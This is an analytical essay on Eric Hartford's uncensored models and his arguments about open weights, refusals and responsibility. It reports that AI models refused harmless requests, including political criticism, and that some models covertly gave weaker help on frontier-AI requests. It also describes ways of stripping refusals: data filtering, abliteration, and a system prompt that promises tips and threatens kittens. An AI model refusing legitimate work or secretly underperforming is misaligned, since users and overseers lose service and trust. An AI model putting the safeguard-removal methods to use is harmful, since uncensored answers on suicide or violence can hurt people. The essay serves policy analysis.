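# Eric Hartford on open weights, AI regulation and the safety policies of AI labs

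## Eric Hartford, his models and the 2023 essay

Eric Hartford is a software engineer who makes language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishes them for anyone to use. He is best known for Dolphin, a family of models that he trains to refuse as little as possible. Between 2023 and 2025 he argued for such models in blog posts, interviews and the notes published with his models. His main claims are that whoever runs a model should set its limits, that users are responsible for misuse, and that nobody can stop open release. Each claim bears on what governments should regulate and what AI companies should build into their products.

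### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A chatbot starts out as a base model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers. A base model mostly just continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, mostly instructions paired with good answers.

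OpenAI is a closed lab because it offers ChatGPT only through its own service and keeps the weights to itself. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba have published the weights of some of their models. Anyone can download these open weights, run the model on their own hardware and fine-tune it again, which can undo the first round of training. Christopher Mims made that point in an April 2024 Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2024) reposted in *Uncensored AIs Provide Anti-Woke Training Data Whether True Or Not*. Stripping a model's safeguards once took time and deep expertise, but according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the process has lately become far more accessible and more popular.

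A refusal is an answer that declines a request, usually on grounds of safety, law or ethics. Hartford nearly always uses "alignment" to mean the refusals and values that training puts into a model. Many researchers use the word more broadly, for the whole problem of getting AI to act as people intend.

Whoever runs a trained model can still shape its behaviour with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The model card (the notes published with a model) for Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* has a simple example. Its system prompt sets the model up as a coding assistant that works only in the language Go, and when a user asks for a Python program, the model is supposed to return a Go version. A deployer, a person or organisation that runs a model as a service for others, can set rules this way and can add filters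 or further training on top. Hartford calls such limits an alignment layer.

In early 2023 small teams had open base models to work with but few good answers to train them on, so they usually put a long list of questions to ChatGPT and trained on its replies. Hartford explains in *Uncensored Models* that ChatGPT declined some of the questions or answered them evasively, and those replies went into the training data with the rest. The new model learned from them when to refuse and how to word it, without its developers having to choose those rules. His example comes from the data behind WizardLM, an open chat model of the time. The user tells the model to imagine that it is a spy and to hide the message "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations about success. Although this is a word puzzle, the recorded answer is a refusal to help with illegal or unethical activities, "including espionage".

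Hartford's remedy was to filter refusals and biased answers out of the training data, which produces what he calls an uncensored model. A commenter asked how Hartford could tell that an answer was biased, and whether he would just be adding his own bias. The question is fair because, although refusals are easy to recognise, whether an answer seems biased depends a good deal on who is judging it.

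### From WizardLM-Uncensored to Dolphin

Hartford (2026) writes in *The With Programming Language* that he has worked as a software engineer for 25 years. Thompson (2023) reports in the New York Times article *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* that he spent some of that time at Microsoft, which laid him off in 2022. Thompson writes that ChatGPT dazzled Hartford, then frustrated him by declining certain questions for ethical reasons. He responded with WizardLM-Uncensored, a retrained version of WizardLM. The edit history of Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* (2023) shows that he tidied the files and rewrote the notes between 9 and 12 May 2023. By mid-May he had released versions in three sizes.

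Hartford's next model, Samantha, released on 28 May 2023, is a companion chatbot that claims to be sentient and is named after the AI in the film *Her*. He spent six days and $1,000 using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write about 6,000 training conversations. He specified that Samantha should not help with anything illegal or take part in romance, sex or role play. In his announcement, he asked people not to request an uncensored version: "she's my daughter, man". Within a fortnight of defending models without refusals, he had trained refusals into one of his own. He evidently saw no conflict in this, having decided what the model was for and set its limits to match.

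Filtering had not worked as completely as Hartford expected. On 3 June he reported that two of his newer models still refused some requests, although he had trained them on data with no refusals. He concluded that the base model must have formed opinions of its own from the culture it had absorbed. "Opinions" may be too strong a word for patterns in text, but his observation means that ChatGPT's answers cannot have been the only source of refusals. When Thompson's newspaper tested WizardLM-Uncensored, the model declined to explain how to build a bomb, yet it offered ways of harming people and detailed instructions for using drugs, which ChatGPT would not give. An uncensored model therefore refuses much less, but it may still refuse some requests.

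Dolphin began as an attempt to reproduce Orca, a fairly small model described by Microsoft researchers that learned from GPT-4's step-by-step explanations as well as its answers. In *Dolphin*, the announcement of 2 July 2023, Hartford writes that he expected Microsoft to release the model but doubted that it would release the training data, so he set out to rebuild the data with a group of volunteers. They took a public collection of tasks and had OpenAI's models answer them, about one million with GPT-4 and 3.5 million with the cheaper GPT-3.5. Then they filtered out refusals, evasions and bias. Hartford published the dataset under a licence that allows commercial use, and planned to train Dolphin on half a dozen different base models, so that users could add whatever alignment they liked.

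By then the data was finished, but the training, which takes a lot of computing power, was not. On 30 August 2023, *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) announced that Andreessen Horowitz, the Silicon Valley venture capital firm also known as a16z, would give grants to a small group of open-source developers without taking a stake in their work. Bornstein and Radovanovic praised several kinds of project, including "removing censorship from LLM outputs" (an LLM is a large language model). Hartford was one of the first recipients. He told 404 Media (*Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*) that the firm had paid for the computing needed to complete Dolphin and had no control over it. Its one condition was that it could decide whether he thanked it publicly on release. The firm did not say how much it was giving.

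Despite the grant, Hartford's first Dolphin, a model with 13 billion parameters, was by his own account "a flop". In November 2023 he said he had started over and decided to buy hardware instead of renting it. He was assembling eight servers in his garage, each with eight graphics processors, and working out how many circuit breakers he would need for the air conditioning.

When Mistral released a new model, Mixtral, on Friday 8 December 2023, Hartford started training a Dolphin version the next day, before the standard tools supported it. Within ten days he was answering users' questions about it on his blog. He also collected examples of what people did with Dolphin. The first was a chatbot for members of an online support group for addiction, whose staff wrote to thank him. A single testimonial that he chose himself is weak evidence of how people use the models in general, but it does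 show a use unrelated to forbidden content.

By April 2024 Hartford was working for Abacus AI, a San Francisco company, where he helped to create Liberated Qwen, a model built on one of Alibaba's. Mims reported that it would respond to any request, and that its only constraint was to give priority to the system prompt, if whoever ran it had written one. This closely matches Hartford's view of where limits belong. He also founded a group called Cognitive Computations, now Quixi AI, whose listed core values include "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations", a play on the American constitutional right to bear arms. A separate account now hosts the Dolphin models. In May 2026 Hartford was working on a programming language named With.

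### The essay of May 2023

Hartford published "Uncensored Models" on 15 May 2023, days after releasing the models. Most of the essay is a technical tutorial, because people kept asking him how he had made the models. A short passage near the top is still his fullest explanation of why he thinks such models should exist.

Hartford opens the essay by conceding that OpenAI's alignment is "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and that it is "unarguably a good thing" for popular chatbots on the open web to resist controversial and dangerous questions. He sees no worthy goal in spreading instructions for bombs or methamphetamine. Refusals also protect the company behind the service from political, legal and publicity trouble. He does not oppose all refusals, though people who know only the essay's title could easily think so. The essay is about people who run a model for their own purposes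 and get another company's refusals with it.

He gives four reasons for that situation, beginning with culture. In 2023 he thought ChatGPT followed American popular culture and American law and leaned towards liberal and progressive politics. For the political lean, he linked to a Brookings Institution analysis and to news stories, including one from Fox News that a commenter held against him. But there are other countries, each with its own factions, and he writes that "every demographic and interest group deserves their model". He says the way forward is "composable alignment", meaning limits that people can choose and combine for themselves. He adds that even if one correct set of values existed, there would be no reason to expect it to be OpenAI's. This part of the argument does not need the claim about political bias, because a chatbot in the exact middle of American politics would still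 reflect American culture.

Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. Hartford gives novelists as an example and points to *Game of Thrones*, a story full of murder and torture that many aligned models would refuse to help write. Erotic role play is legal, whatever one thinks of it. And a person may ask how a bomb works out of curiosity, which is different from building one. The bomb question is the hard case. A few lines earlier, Hartford had agreed that public chatbots are right to resist it, so in his view the same request can be acceptable or not depending on where the model runs. The novelist's complaint is easier to accept, since refusing to write a fictional murder doesn't clearly protect anyone.

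Hartford also argues from ownership. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he writes. His toaster does not decide for itself when to make toast, and when he asks his own model something, he wants an answer and no argument. Many readers will find this appealing, and both 404 Media and Thompson quoted from the passage. But the argument is about a person who already has the model, and it does little to settle whether somebody should publish that model for everyone. He ends the essay by comparing his models to a knife, a car and a lighter, and tells users that they are responsible for what they do with the output.

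His last reason is about engineering. Groups that want to add their own limits need a model that follows instructions and has no limits yet, because otherwise there is "nothing to build alignment on top of". He overstates this a little, since two weeks later he trained Samantha, including its limits, directly from a base model. Still, teaching a base model to follow instructions takes work, and a ready-made model without refusals would save each group from repeating that work or working around someone else's rules.

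He spends little effort on people who think uncensored models should not exist. He says they are not very interesting or nuanced and are probably on the wrong blog. The essay contains no real answer to the strongest objection to it, which is that some uses of a freely available model could hurt people who never chose to run it.

### What he has said, and what others have said for him

Hartford's blog is the best source for his views, though much of it concerns hardware and software and only a few posts discuss politics. The main political post after 2023 is "The Demonization of DeepSeek" (4 October 2025), which attacks a US government evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also posts on X and has given at least one long interview, a 43-minute episode of the podcast The AI Revolution titled *The Eric Hartford Interview* (2025). The host's published summary lists subjects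 such as universal basic income and whether AI will outlast humanity, but the wording is the host's, so it is a poor guide to what Hartford concluded.

On 17 May 2023 Hartford published *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, a blog post in which he asked GPT-4 to argue against his essay and then to defend it. GPT-4's defence brings in free speech, innovation and the enforcement of laws against misuse. It reads like a fuller version of Hartford's case and could easily be quoted as his by mistake. His own contribution is a short introduction, in which he says that both sides have some validity and that his argument is stronger "and, of course, correct".

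The model cards are also hard to attribute to Hartford alone, because he often worked with others. *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2* lists both Hartford and Fernandes at the top of its card, but the text includes "I have filtered the dataset", and it is unclear who "I" is. The card for *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.2 3B* includes the line "You decide the alignment". This is consistent with Hartford's other writing, but it describes a group's product, so it is weaker evidence of his views than an essay under his name alone.

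Direct quotations in the press are better evidence of Hartford's views than the descriptions around them. Hartford told 404 Media explicitly that he does not oppose alignment and would leave it to service providers, a much milder position than readers might expect from the article's headline. The account of his frustration with ChatGPT is Thompson's paraphrase. The label "extreme libertarians" in the introduction to Low's repost is the blogger's, and neither Mims nor Hartford used it.

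He has said very little about particular laws. Even the DeepSeek essay, the most political post on his blog, is about a standards agency's report.

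## His criticism of refusals and who he thinks should set a model's limits

"I do not oppose alignment," Hartford told 404 Media in 2023. He objected to companies building it into the model itself, where everyone who builds on the model gets it too. He thought service providers should set the limits, and said Catholic community services, Planned Parenthood, Disney and the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A could each have their own AI.

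Planned Parenthood is an American health organisation whose clinics provide abortions, and the Catholic Church teaches that abortion is wrong. Hartford did not explain the example in detail, but a pregnant woman might ask each organisation's chatbot what her options are. If both chatbots run on a model trained to give one company's answer, that answer will conflict with the position of at least one of the organisations.

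### Limits in separate layers

Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to follow instructions and to decline some of them at the same time. Hartford told 404 Media that he was separating the two into layers. He filters out the refusals so that the first round of training produces a model that follows instructions without refusing. A deployer then adds limits to suit its service, and users have whatever freedom the deployer leaves them.

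A system prompt is the quickest way to add those limits, since it takes a few lines of text and no training. In the Dolphin announcement of July 2023, Hartford instead suggested a "personalized alignment LoRA", a small set of extra weights that developers train separately and attach to a finished model. With this form of composable alignment, the Catholic service and Planned Parenthood could each train a LoRA on conversations they approve of, while both use the same Dolphin model.

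By October 2025 Hartford was recommending another safeguard. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he tells people who build products to test any model for weaknesses and not to rely solely on its own guardrails. He suggests running a guard model beside it, a second model that checks each request and reply so that the deployer can block either. His examples are Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. This is ordinary safety advice, though it may surprise readers who know Hartford only for his uncensored models. It also gives large AI companies back some of the say over a model's limits, because a deployer that uses either guard model unmodified relies on Meta's or Alibaba's idea of what is unsafe.

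How much say the user has is less clear. In the same essay, Hartford writes that AI should serve "users, not corporations or governments". But in the arrangement he described to 404 Media, Disney, a corporation, would decide what its chatbot tells people, and users could no more change its rules than ChatGPT users can change OpenAI's. Hartford would presumably answer that they can go elsewhere or run a model at home, since his 2023 essay says that open source is about letting people choose. That is a fair answer for someone with a good computer and some patience, but not much help to a patient or pupil whose clinic or school has already picked the chatbot.

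### Samantha

Hartford built Samantha, his companion model of May 2023, partly to escape a limit that big companies put on their models. In *Meet Samantha*, he complains that these companies align their models not to show sentience, as if it were something shameful, although he says he has no position on whether the models are sentient. Samantha would claim to be sentient and defend the claim.

He then wrote many limits of his own. The list of traits he gave GPT-4 for the character has more than twenty entries. Besides the bans on illegal help, romance and role play, it includes patience with abusive users and a rule never to tell the joke about why scientists don't trust atoms. In a sample he published, the user asks Samantha to hack a system, and Samantha replies that this goes against "my guiding principles". Samantha learned to refuse much as WizardLM had, by copying an OpenAI model,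 but this time Hartford chose the refusals.

Hartford ruled out romance and sex because, he wrote, "There are a million sexbots, the world doesn't need one more." He gave no safety reason. Thirteen days earlier, he had called erotic role play a legitimate use of a model, whether or not other people approve of it. The two statements are consistent only if a model's maker may shape it to their own taste and everyone else is free to make a different one.

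Choosing Samantha's limits did not give him full control over how it behaved. Two days after the release, he reported that its answers were stiff and that it often would not commit to an opinion, although he had built it to express opinions. He thought it had learned its training examples too closely. He planned to add 1,000 to 2,000 conversations in which the user persuades an undecided Samantha to take a side.

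In a discussion on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the models, titled *Samantha wants to be your friend and companion?*, a user called MrDevolver asked Hartford for a version that would "fix" the model's wish to be only a friend. "I won't do it," Hartford answered, and added that his blog taught people how to do it themselves. An OpenAI customer who dislikes a refusal can't change the model this way, because OpenAI keeps the weights. Hartford had also published his whole list of rules, whereas he had complained that ChatGPT was a black box whose reasons outsiders couldn't know. His objection, then, is mainly to limits that the person running a model can neither see nor change.

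MrDevolver was free in theory to change Samantha, but he looked at the instructions, decided they were too hard for someone with no experience, and hoped somebody else would do it.

### From political bias to control

In May 2023 Hartford complained mostly about ChatGPT's politics and the requests it blocked. That November, on X, he praised an Atlantic article, "AI's Spicy-Mayo Problem", about chatbots that refuse harmless requests.

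Later evidence supports Hartford's complaint about blocked requests. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, a test of how models handle political requests. It found that models gave no explanation for some refusals and cited law, company policy or safety for others. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, warned that material criticising governments could put people at risk, especially if protesters used it. Criticising a government is one of the clearest cases of legitimate speech. The Board also warned that users may not realise how much answers differ between models and between countries. These findings don't show that the models lean left, which was Hartford's other complaint.

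By the end of 2024 the emphasis had moved. The Dolphin 3.0 card from Cognitive Computations credits Hartford, Ben Gitter and a contributor called BlouseJury along with the group. A listing by the hosting company Featherless, *dphn/Dolphin3.0-Llama3.2-3B* (2024), dates one version to 30 December 2024. The card has four complaints about the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all from the point of view of a business that wants to put AI into its products:

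- The vendors control the system prompt and change things as they wish, which often breaks customers' software.
- They withdraw older versions of a model or alter them, sometimes without telling anyone.
- They set one alignment for every customer, whatever the application.
- They can see every query and might use the data in ways the customer would not want.

The same passage appears in the notes for later models, including *Dolphin 3.0 R1 Mistral 24B* and Dolphin X1 8B, whose card AlphaNeural reproduces.

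The list no longer includes political bias or the novelist who wants help writing about a murder. This is partly because the card is addressed to businesses and so talks about business problems. It also credits several people, so it is impossible to tell how much of the wording is Hartford's. But the DeepSeek essay, which he published under his own name, shows a similar change. In it he says it is unsurprising that a Chinese model reflects Chinese perspectives, because every model reflects its training data, and that the real dispute is over who gets to build, share and understand AI. In 2023 he had treated ChatGPT's political bias as a reason for wanting other models. Two years later he seems to accept that every model has some bias, and to care more about who controls it.

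The card's complaint about prompts is overstated, because businesses that pay to build on closed models normally write their own system prompt. The vendor's training still determines what a prompt can achieve, however. The complaint about silent changes is stronger. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) passed on a Wired report about Anthropic. The company had said in a document about its Claude Fable and Mythos models that they would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, but customers still had no say in the limit.

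A business could solve three of these problems with any open-weight model, even one that often refuses requests. If it runs Meta's Llama on its own machines, it keeps control of its prompt, version and data. It needs a model like Dolphin only to address the complaint about alignment. The card is therefore a better argument for open weights than for removing refusals.

The complaint about control can also appeal to people with very different politics. *AI alignment is censorship*, published online by Reboot, raises the fear that American technology companies will give in to a government intent on censorship, and that a chatbot will berate a parent who asks for advice about a queer child. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, objects to the "very small set of entities" that decide what is acceptable.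 A company could answer Hartford's 2023 criticism by making its chatbot more neutral, but that would not satisfy Weidmann or Reboot, because the company would still decide what is acceptable.

### How well the layers separate

Hartford's design depends on being able to remove a model's existing limits before adding new ones. In December 2023, a commenter on *dolphin-mixtral-8x7b*, his post about Dolphin 2.5, reported testing the model by asking how to kill someone and get away with it. The model had declined to help with anything that might be illegal. Hartford replied that he had trained it on data with no refusals, but that "the base model still has it's opinions" (his spelling), and that the commenter needed to use a system prompt.

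The prompt he had written for this purpose promises the model and its mother a $2,000 tip whenever the model obeys, and warns that a kitten will die horribly whenever it refuses. Hartford said that this made Dolphin "over-the-top uncensored", although the model occasionally remarked in its answers that no kittens had come to harm. In his design, deployers use the system prompt to add limits, but here he used it to remove limits that remained after filtering. The fix was workable, but a deployer who builds on such a model inherits some limits and has no list of them.

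Political opinions can survive as well. In June 2023 Hartford made a model called Based-30b by training Meta's Llama on a small set of conversations, which he meant to draw out the base model's views while adding as little bias as possible. The model called capitalism a flawed system based on "profits, competition, and greed" when he asked for an opinion, and defended people's freedom to express their sexuality and gender identity when he asked for something controversial. Hartford wrote that these opinions all came from Llama. He could not be sure, because his data included his own talks with the model and an interview with LaMDA, a Google chatbot, and either might have influenced its answers. If he was right, removing ChatGPT's answers from the training data would not be enough to give Republicans the model he thought they deserved.

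He also told 404 Media that "the information is already in the base model", which would mean that removing refusals adds no dangerous knowledge. But the information is there only if whoever trained the base model left it in. NPR mentions early research in which filtering material on biological weapons out of the training data made models less likely to give harmful information.

Filtering of this kind reduces harmful answers but may not eliminate them. Still, a deployer cannot recover the lost knowledge by removing a layer. Somebody would have to train the model again on the missing material, whether they were an attacker or a laboratory that wanted the knowledge for defensive research. Hartford's design offers no way around a limit that the original developer sets by leaving material out of training.

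The deployer's own layer has a different weakness, because it applies only to people who reach the model through that deployer. Clients of the Catholic service would never hold the weights, so they would have to trick its chatbot to get around the rules. Anyone else could download the same Dolphin and run it without them. Refusals trained into the weights are no longer much harder to get around, since Weidmann's tool, Heretic, can strip them from an open-weight model in a few minutes, after two lines of instructions. Trained-in refusals do still affect people who use a model as it comes.

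### The case for central limits

AI companies have better reasons to set limits themselves than the legal and publicity worries Hartford acknowledged in 2023. A company that runs its own model can see how people misuse it and fix the problem for all users at once. NPR points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people ask it once they run it on their own computers. Large companies also employ many people to teach models when to refuse, while a small charity that wants a chatbot may have nobody who knows how to test one for dangerous answers.

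Some of the danger lies outside the subjects a deployer would think to check. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that he worried more about encouragement than information. He described altered models that call a plan to build a bomb a great idea, which could push an isolated person further. Centrally set limits do not reliably prevent this either. People have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite their safeguards, and other users complain that the same chatbots refuse innocent requests.

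Hartford's essays do not address this argument directly, so his reply has to be inferred. He would probably agree that a public chatbot needs limits and point out that, under his design, OpenAI could keep all of its existing limits. He might add that a deployer can draw on outside expertise, for example by using a guard model, and knows its users better than the vendor does. That reply would be persuasive in the case of a police force that wants to simulate a terrorist attack, or a security team whose ordinary questions sound like crimes.

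The argument would be less persuasive for a deployer who adds no safety layer, because nothing in the design requires one. The Dolphin 3.0 card tells people to set a system prompt and warns that the model will otherwise "act in a default way that might not be what you want". Someone who runs Dolphin at home is both deployer and user, so the only limits added are the ones that person chooses.

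## Who answers for harm done with an uncensored model

If someone runs Dolphin at home and does harm with it, Hartford holds that person responsible, just as he would if they had used a knife, a car or a lighter. This rule appeared in the 2023 essay, and he and his group have repeated it on model cards since then, though the wording has changed.

### What the model cards ask of people

The card for Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-13B-V1.0-Uncensored* puts responsibility on users most bluntly. It says that publishing anything the model generates "is the same as publishing it yourself", and that users cannot blame the model for what they do with it. The card adds a gun to the comparison and calls all these things dangerous objects. It is franker about the danger than the essay, in which Hartford also compared his AI to a toaster.

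Hartford advises deployers to add safeguards but does not require them to. On the first Dolphin card, he advises them to "implement your own alignment layer before exposing the model as a service", because the model will comply even with unethical requests. *Dolphin 2.9.3 Mistral Nemo 12b*, a later card credited to Hartford and Cognitive Computations, repeats the advice and then permits any use, so a deployer who ignores the advice does not breach the licence. Hartford's July 2023 announcement of Dolphin restricted the versions built on Meta's first Llama to non-commercial use, but that condition came from Meta.

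OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, is firmer in its listing *Dolphin Llama 3 70B*, where it writes that the model "requires" an external alignment layer for ethical use.

The Dolphin 3.0 model card no longer includes the advice to add safeguards before offering the model to the public. Instead, Cognitive Computations tells people to set a system prompt and calls the user "the creator and originator of any content you generate".

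### What reporters got from the models

Shortly after Andreessen Horowitz announced its grant to Hartford, a reporter for 404 Media ran two of his models locally and put the same questions to ChatGPT, which refused them all. Dolphin first answered a question about suicide with a warning and a hotline number, but described methods when the reporter insisted. It also explained what was wrong with a request for a plan to round up American Jews, but when pressed further, it suggested which government agencies would have to work together. WizardLM-Uncensored answered the same request with an outline for detaining undocumented immigrants.

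The reporter also asked why some races have lower IQs than others. WizardLM-Uncensored's reply called the subject controversial and then claimed there was some evidence for the premise. Dolphin's reply rejected the premise as scientifically unsupported, which is arguably better than ChatGPT's refusal. Thompson's July 2023 test of WizardLM-Uncensored for the New York Times had also given mixed results.

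Each test involved only a few questions. In 404 Media's test, the reporter got harmful answers from Dolphin through persistence alone. The reporter did not say whether those answers were accurate, or whether a search engine would have provided as much information.

### Blame, liability and prevention

"Responsible" can mean that someone is morally to blame, that a court can make them pay, or that they could have stopped the harm. Hartford uses the word in all three senses, but his rule is much stronger as a claim about blame than about the other two.

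A person who asks a model for a scam message aimed at pensioners and then sends it is plainly to blame. But somebody who hands out a tool knowing that some people will misuse it may share the blame, depending on how likely and serious the misuse is and how much good the tool does. Hartford's novelists and curious readers count in his favour. The suicide question is harder for him because the user is the person who gets hurt, and telling suicidal people that they are responsible for the model's answer does nothing to protect them.

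Hartford cannot decide who is legally liable for harm done with his models. A model card can warn users, and the Apache licence on many of his releases limits what users can claim from the people who made the model, but a stranger who loses money to a scam has not agreed to the warning or the licence.

Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, discussed developer liability in the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), after Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network, produced a Nazi tirade. He thought that any broad limit on hateful but legal output would conflict with constitutional protection for speech, but that a judge might see merit in holding a developer liable when its AI defames someone. Grok's developer ran the chatbot itself, and the replies went straight to the public. When someone runs Dolphin on a home computer, nobody else sees the output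 until the user shares it, so Hartford's rule about publishing fits that case better. The rule fits less well when a company puts Dolphin on its website, because the company delivers the answers.

Before release, a developer can try to prevent harm by testing a model, leaving dangerous material out of its training data or deciding not to publish it. After release, a deployer can block requests on its own service, but only the user controls a copy at home. For that copy, Hartford's rule relies on punishment after the harm is done, which deters people only if they expect to be caught and care what happens to them. It does little to deter someone who plans to die in an attack.

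### The comparison with tools

The comparison with tools comes up in an exchange with GPT-4 that Hartford published two days after his essay. He chose GPT-4 because he expected it to be more civil than his human opponents, whom he accused of "shrill demagoguery". GPT-4 wrote the arguments on both sides, following his instructions about which side to take.

GPT-4's best argument against Hartford is that his principle, that every interest group deserves its own model, would also cover a hate group or extremist faction that wants one to spread its ideas. Hartford's examples were Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims, which made the principle look easier to defend than it is. In his defence, GPT-4 wrote that extremists are a matter for law enforcement. It added that people can misuse cars, yet "we do not restrict everyone from driving", and that society instead sets rules and holds drivers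 to account when they break them.

That is the best argument for his side, but cars are an awkward example. Most countries make drivers pass a test and carry insurance, so that victims can be compensated even when the driver has no money. Car makers must meet safety standards, and courts can hold them liable for a defective design. Hartford's rule has nothing equivalent. Lighter makers have duties too, since American rules require disposable lighters to be hard for small children to use. The knife is his best example, because a kitchen knife creates few duties for anyone except the person using it.

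Guns also help his case less than they seem to. In the United States, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 shields gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products. They have that protection because Congress passed a law, not simply because a gun is a tool.

The maker of a model that people run at home cannot see how they misuse it, but the same is true of a knife maker. Dolphin differs in this respect from ChatGPT, whose owner can spot misuse and close an account, and to some extent from cars, because a car maker at least hears about crashes.

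A more serious difference is that a model can supply the plan as well as the means. Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, told NPR that AI is an information system like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. A search engine is a closer comparison than a knife, but it mostly sends people to pages others have written, while a model composes an answer to the particular request, and the user may not know in advance what that answer will contain. The WizardLM card is not entirely consistent on this point, since it attributes "inherent ethical beliefs" to Meta's Llama a few lines before comparing the model to a knife.

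Hartford also set out to remove refusals that earlier versions had, so he is closer to someone who takes the child-resistant catch off lighters and gives them away than to a knife maker. He could reply that nobody designed WizardLM's refusals as a safety feature, since they came from the ChatGPT answers it was trained on, and that some of them blocked harmless requests such as the spy puzzle. That is a good reply for the spy puzzle, but a weak defence for removing a refusal to write a fraud script.

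### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In his 2023 tutorial, Hartford estimated that retraining the smallest WizardLM would take about 26 hours on rented data-centre hardware. Many people have since made uncensored models. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or cards contained words such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak". By 9 September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories, most of them holding a single model, from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. They are a small share of the more than two million models on the site, and one mainstream model from Alibaba alone had 38.4 million downloads.

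Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. Nearly all were plain requests, such as for a phishing script, with no attempt to trick the model. GPT-5 graded the answers. In a sample of 300, it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time about whether the model had complied. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified models with 19.2%. Larger models were not consistently more or less compliant. One unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 39%, so developers' built-in refusals are not always dependable.

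The sample included two repackaged WizardLM-Uncensored models. In his September 2025 preprint, Sokhansanj reported that they complied with 84% and 82% of the prompts, above the average of 74.1% for modified models in that version. The two figures are approximate because he used a weaker grading model, which matched his judgement in 89% of the later sample. Still, the compliance rates of these models, based on Hartford's 2023 method, compared well with those of much newer ones.

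The study measures how many such models exist and how readily they comply, but it does not measure the harm they cause. One person may download the same model many times. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count probably includes models made for fiction or companionship. GPT-5 graded whether a model had complied, but a compliant answer can still be wrong or useless. Some prompts tested for violations of Chinese rules, including rules on social stability, and other countries may not consider such requests unsafe.

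Sokhansanj cites an experiment in which another team showed that it could produce basic malware with an uncensored model, then refine it into ransomware with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. A criminal who did the same would be to blame, but the developers of both models would have supplied the means, including the developer that kept safeguards in place.

Sokhansanj also found only one uncensored model among the 529 that OpenRouter offered in October 2025. If other hosting services are similar, most people who use these models run them themselves, and Hartford's advice to deployers reaches few of them. Distribution is much more concentrated, with the 20 largest accounts receiving 85.8% of the downloads. Hartford's group, Quixi AI, was twelfth in the preprint's chart. Sokhansanj thinks this concentration gives the community a chance to regulate itself, because there are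 few enough large providers to talk to. Holding them to account may be harder, since many use pseudonyms. He could only tentatively identify TheBloke, one of the largest, although the first Dolphin model card lists TheBloke under a full name as a member of Hartford's team.

According to NPR, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove its ability to refuse, without the retraining that Hartford used. Sokhansanj's earlier total is larger because it also includes models changed in other ways.

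NPR's examples of misuse are anecdotal. Several X users said they had made pornography with abliterated models. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit group, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack on an American building. On a cybercrime forum, a user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic. NPR did not link any of these cases to Hartford's models. Some of the pornography may have been legal, and the chat room claim does not show that an attack took place. Still, the examples suggest that some people with violent or criminal aims look for models without refusals, which reporters could not establish by testing the models themselves.

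The small number of known cases is not very reassuring, because people can use these models offline and unobserved. The person in the chat room drew attention by talking about it. Someone who kept quiet might leave no sign that a model was involved, and under Hartford's rule only that person has to answer for the harm.

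## Restricting open weights and regulating AI

In July 2023 Hartford told the New York Times that nobody could stop uncensored models. He compared them to the printing press and the car, which he thought people were always going to invent, though "maybe you could have pushed it off another decade or two". In his essay two months earlier he had written "Even Google knows this is inevitable", with a link to a leaked memo in which a Google employee warned that open-source developers were catching up with the company. The memo was one employee's view of the competition, and Hartford added no argument of his own.

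Both of his examples are inventions, and the language model had already been invented by 2023. Companies could still decide whether to keep publishing the weights of new models, and a government can influence that decision. Even an inevitable technology can be regulated, as the press and the car were after they arrived. English law required a licence for most printed books until 1695, some two centuries after printing reached the country.

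### What a delay would be worth

Some people who favour restrictions would be delighted with the decade or two that Hartford mentions as though it hardly mattered. Software companies could fix many security holes in ten years, which is more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a letter of 28 July 2026 in which 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for limits on open weights, but they evidently thought extra time was worth having.

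Whether anyone could get such a delay depends on who makes the base models. Thompson wrote in 2023 that only a few groups had built a model from scratch. Even Open Assistant, a chatbot that 13,500 volunteers helped make in five months, started from existing models. Hartford has also started from existing models, including ones made by Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. In November 2023 he wrote that he would eventually train a base model himself, but he has not announced one on his blog since. If those companies stopped publishing weights, he could keep retraining their old models, but these would fall further behind each year.

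However, the history of one of the models Open Assistant was built on supports his case. Meta at first gave the model only to researchers, but it quickly leaked to the public.

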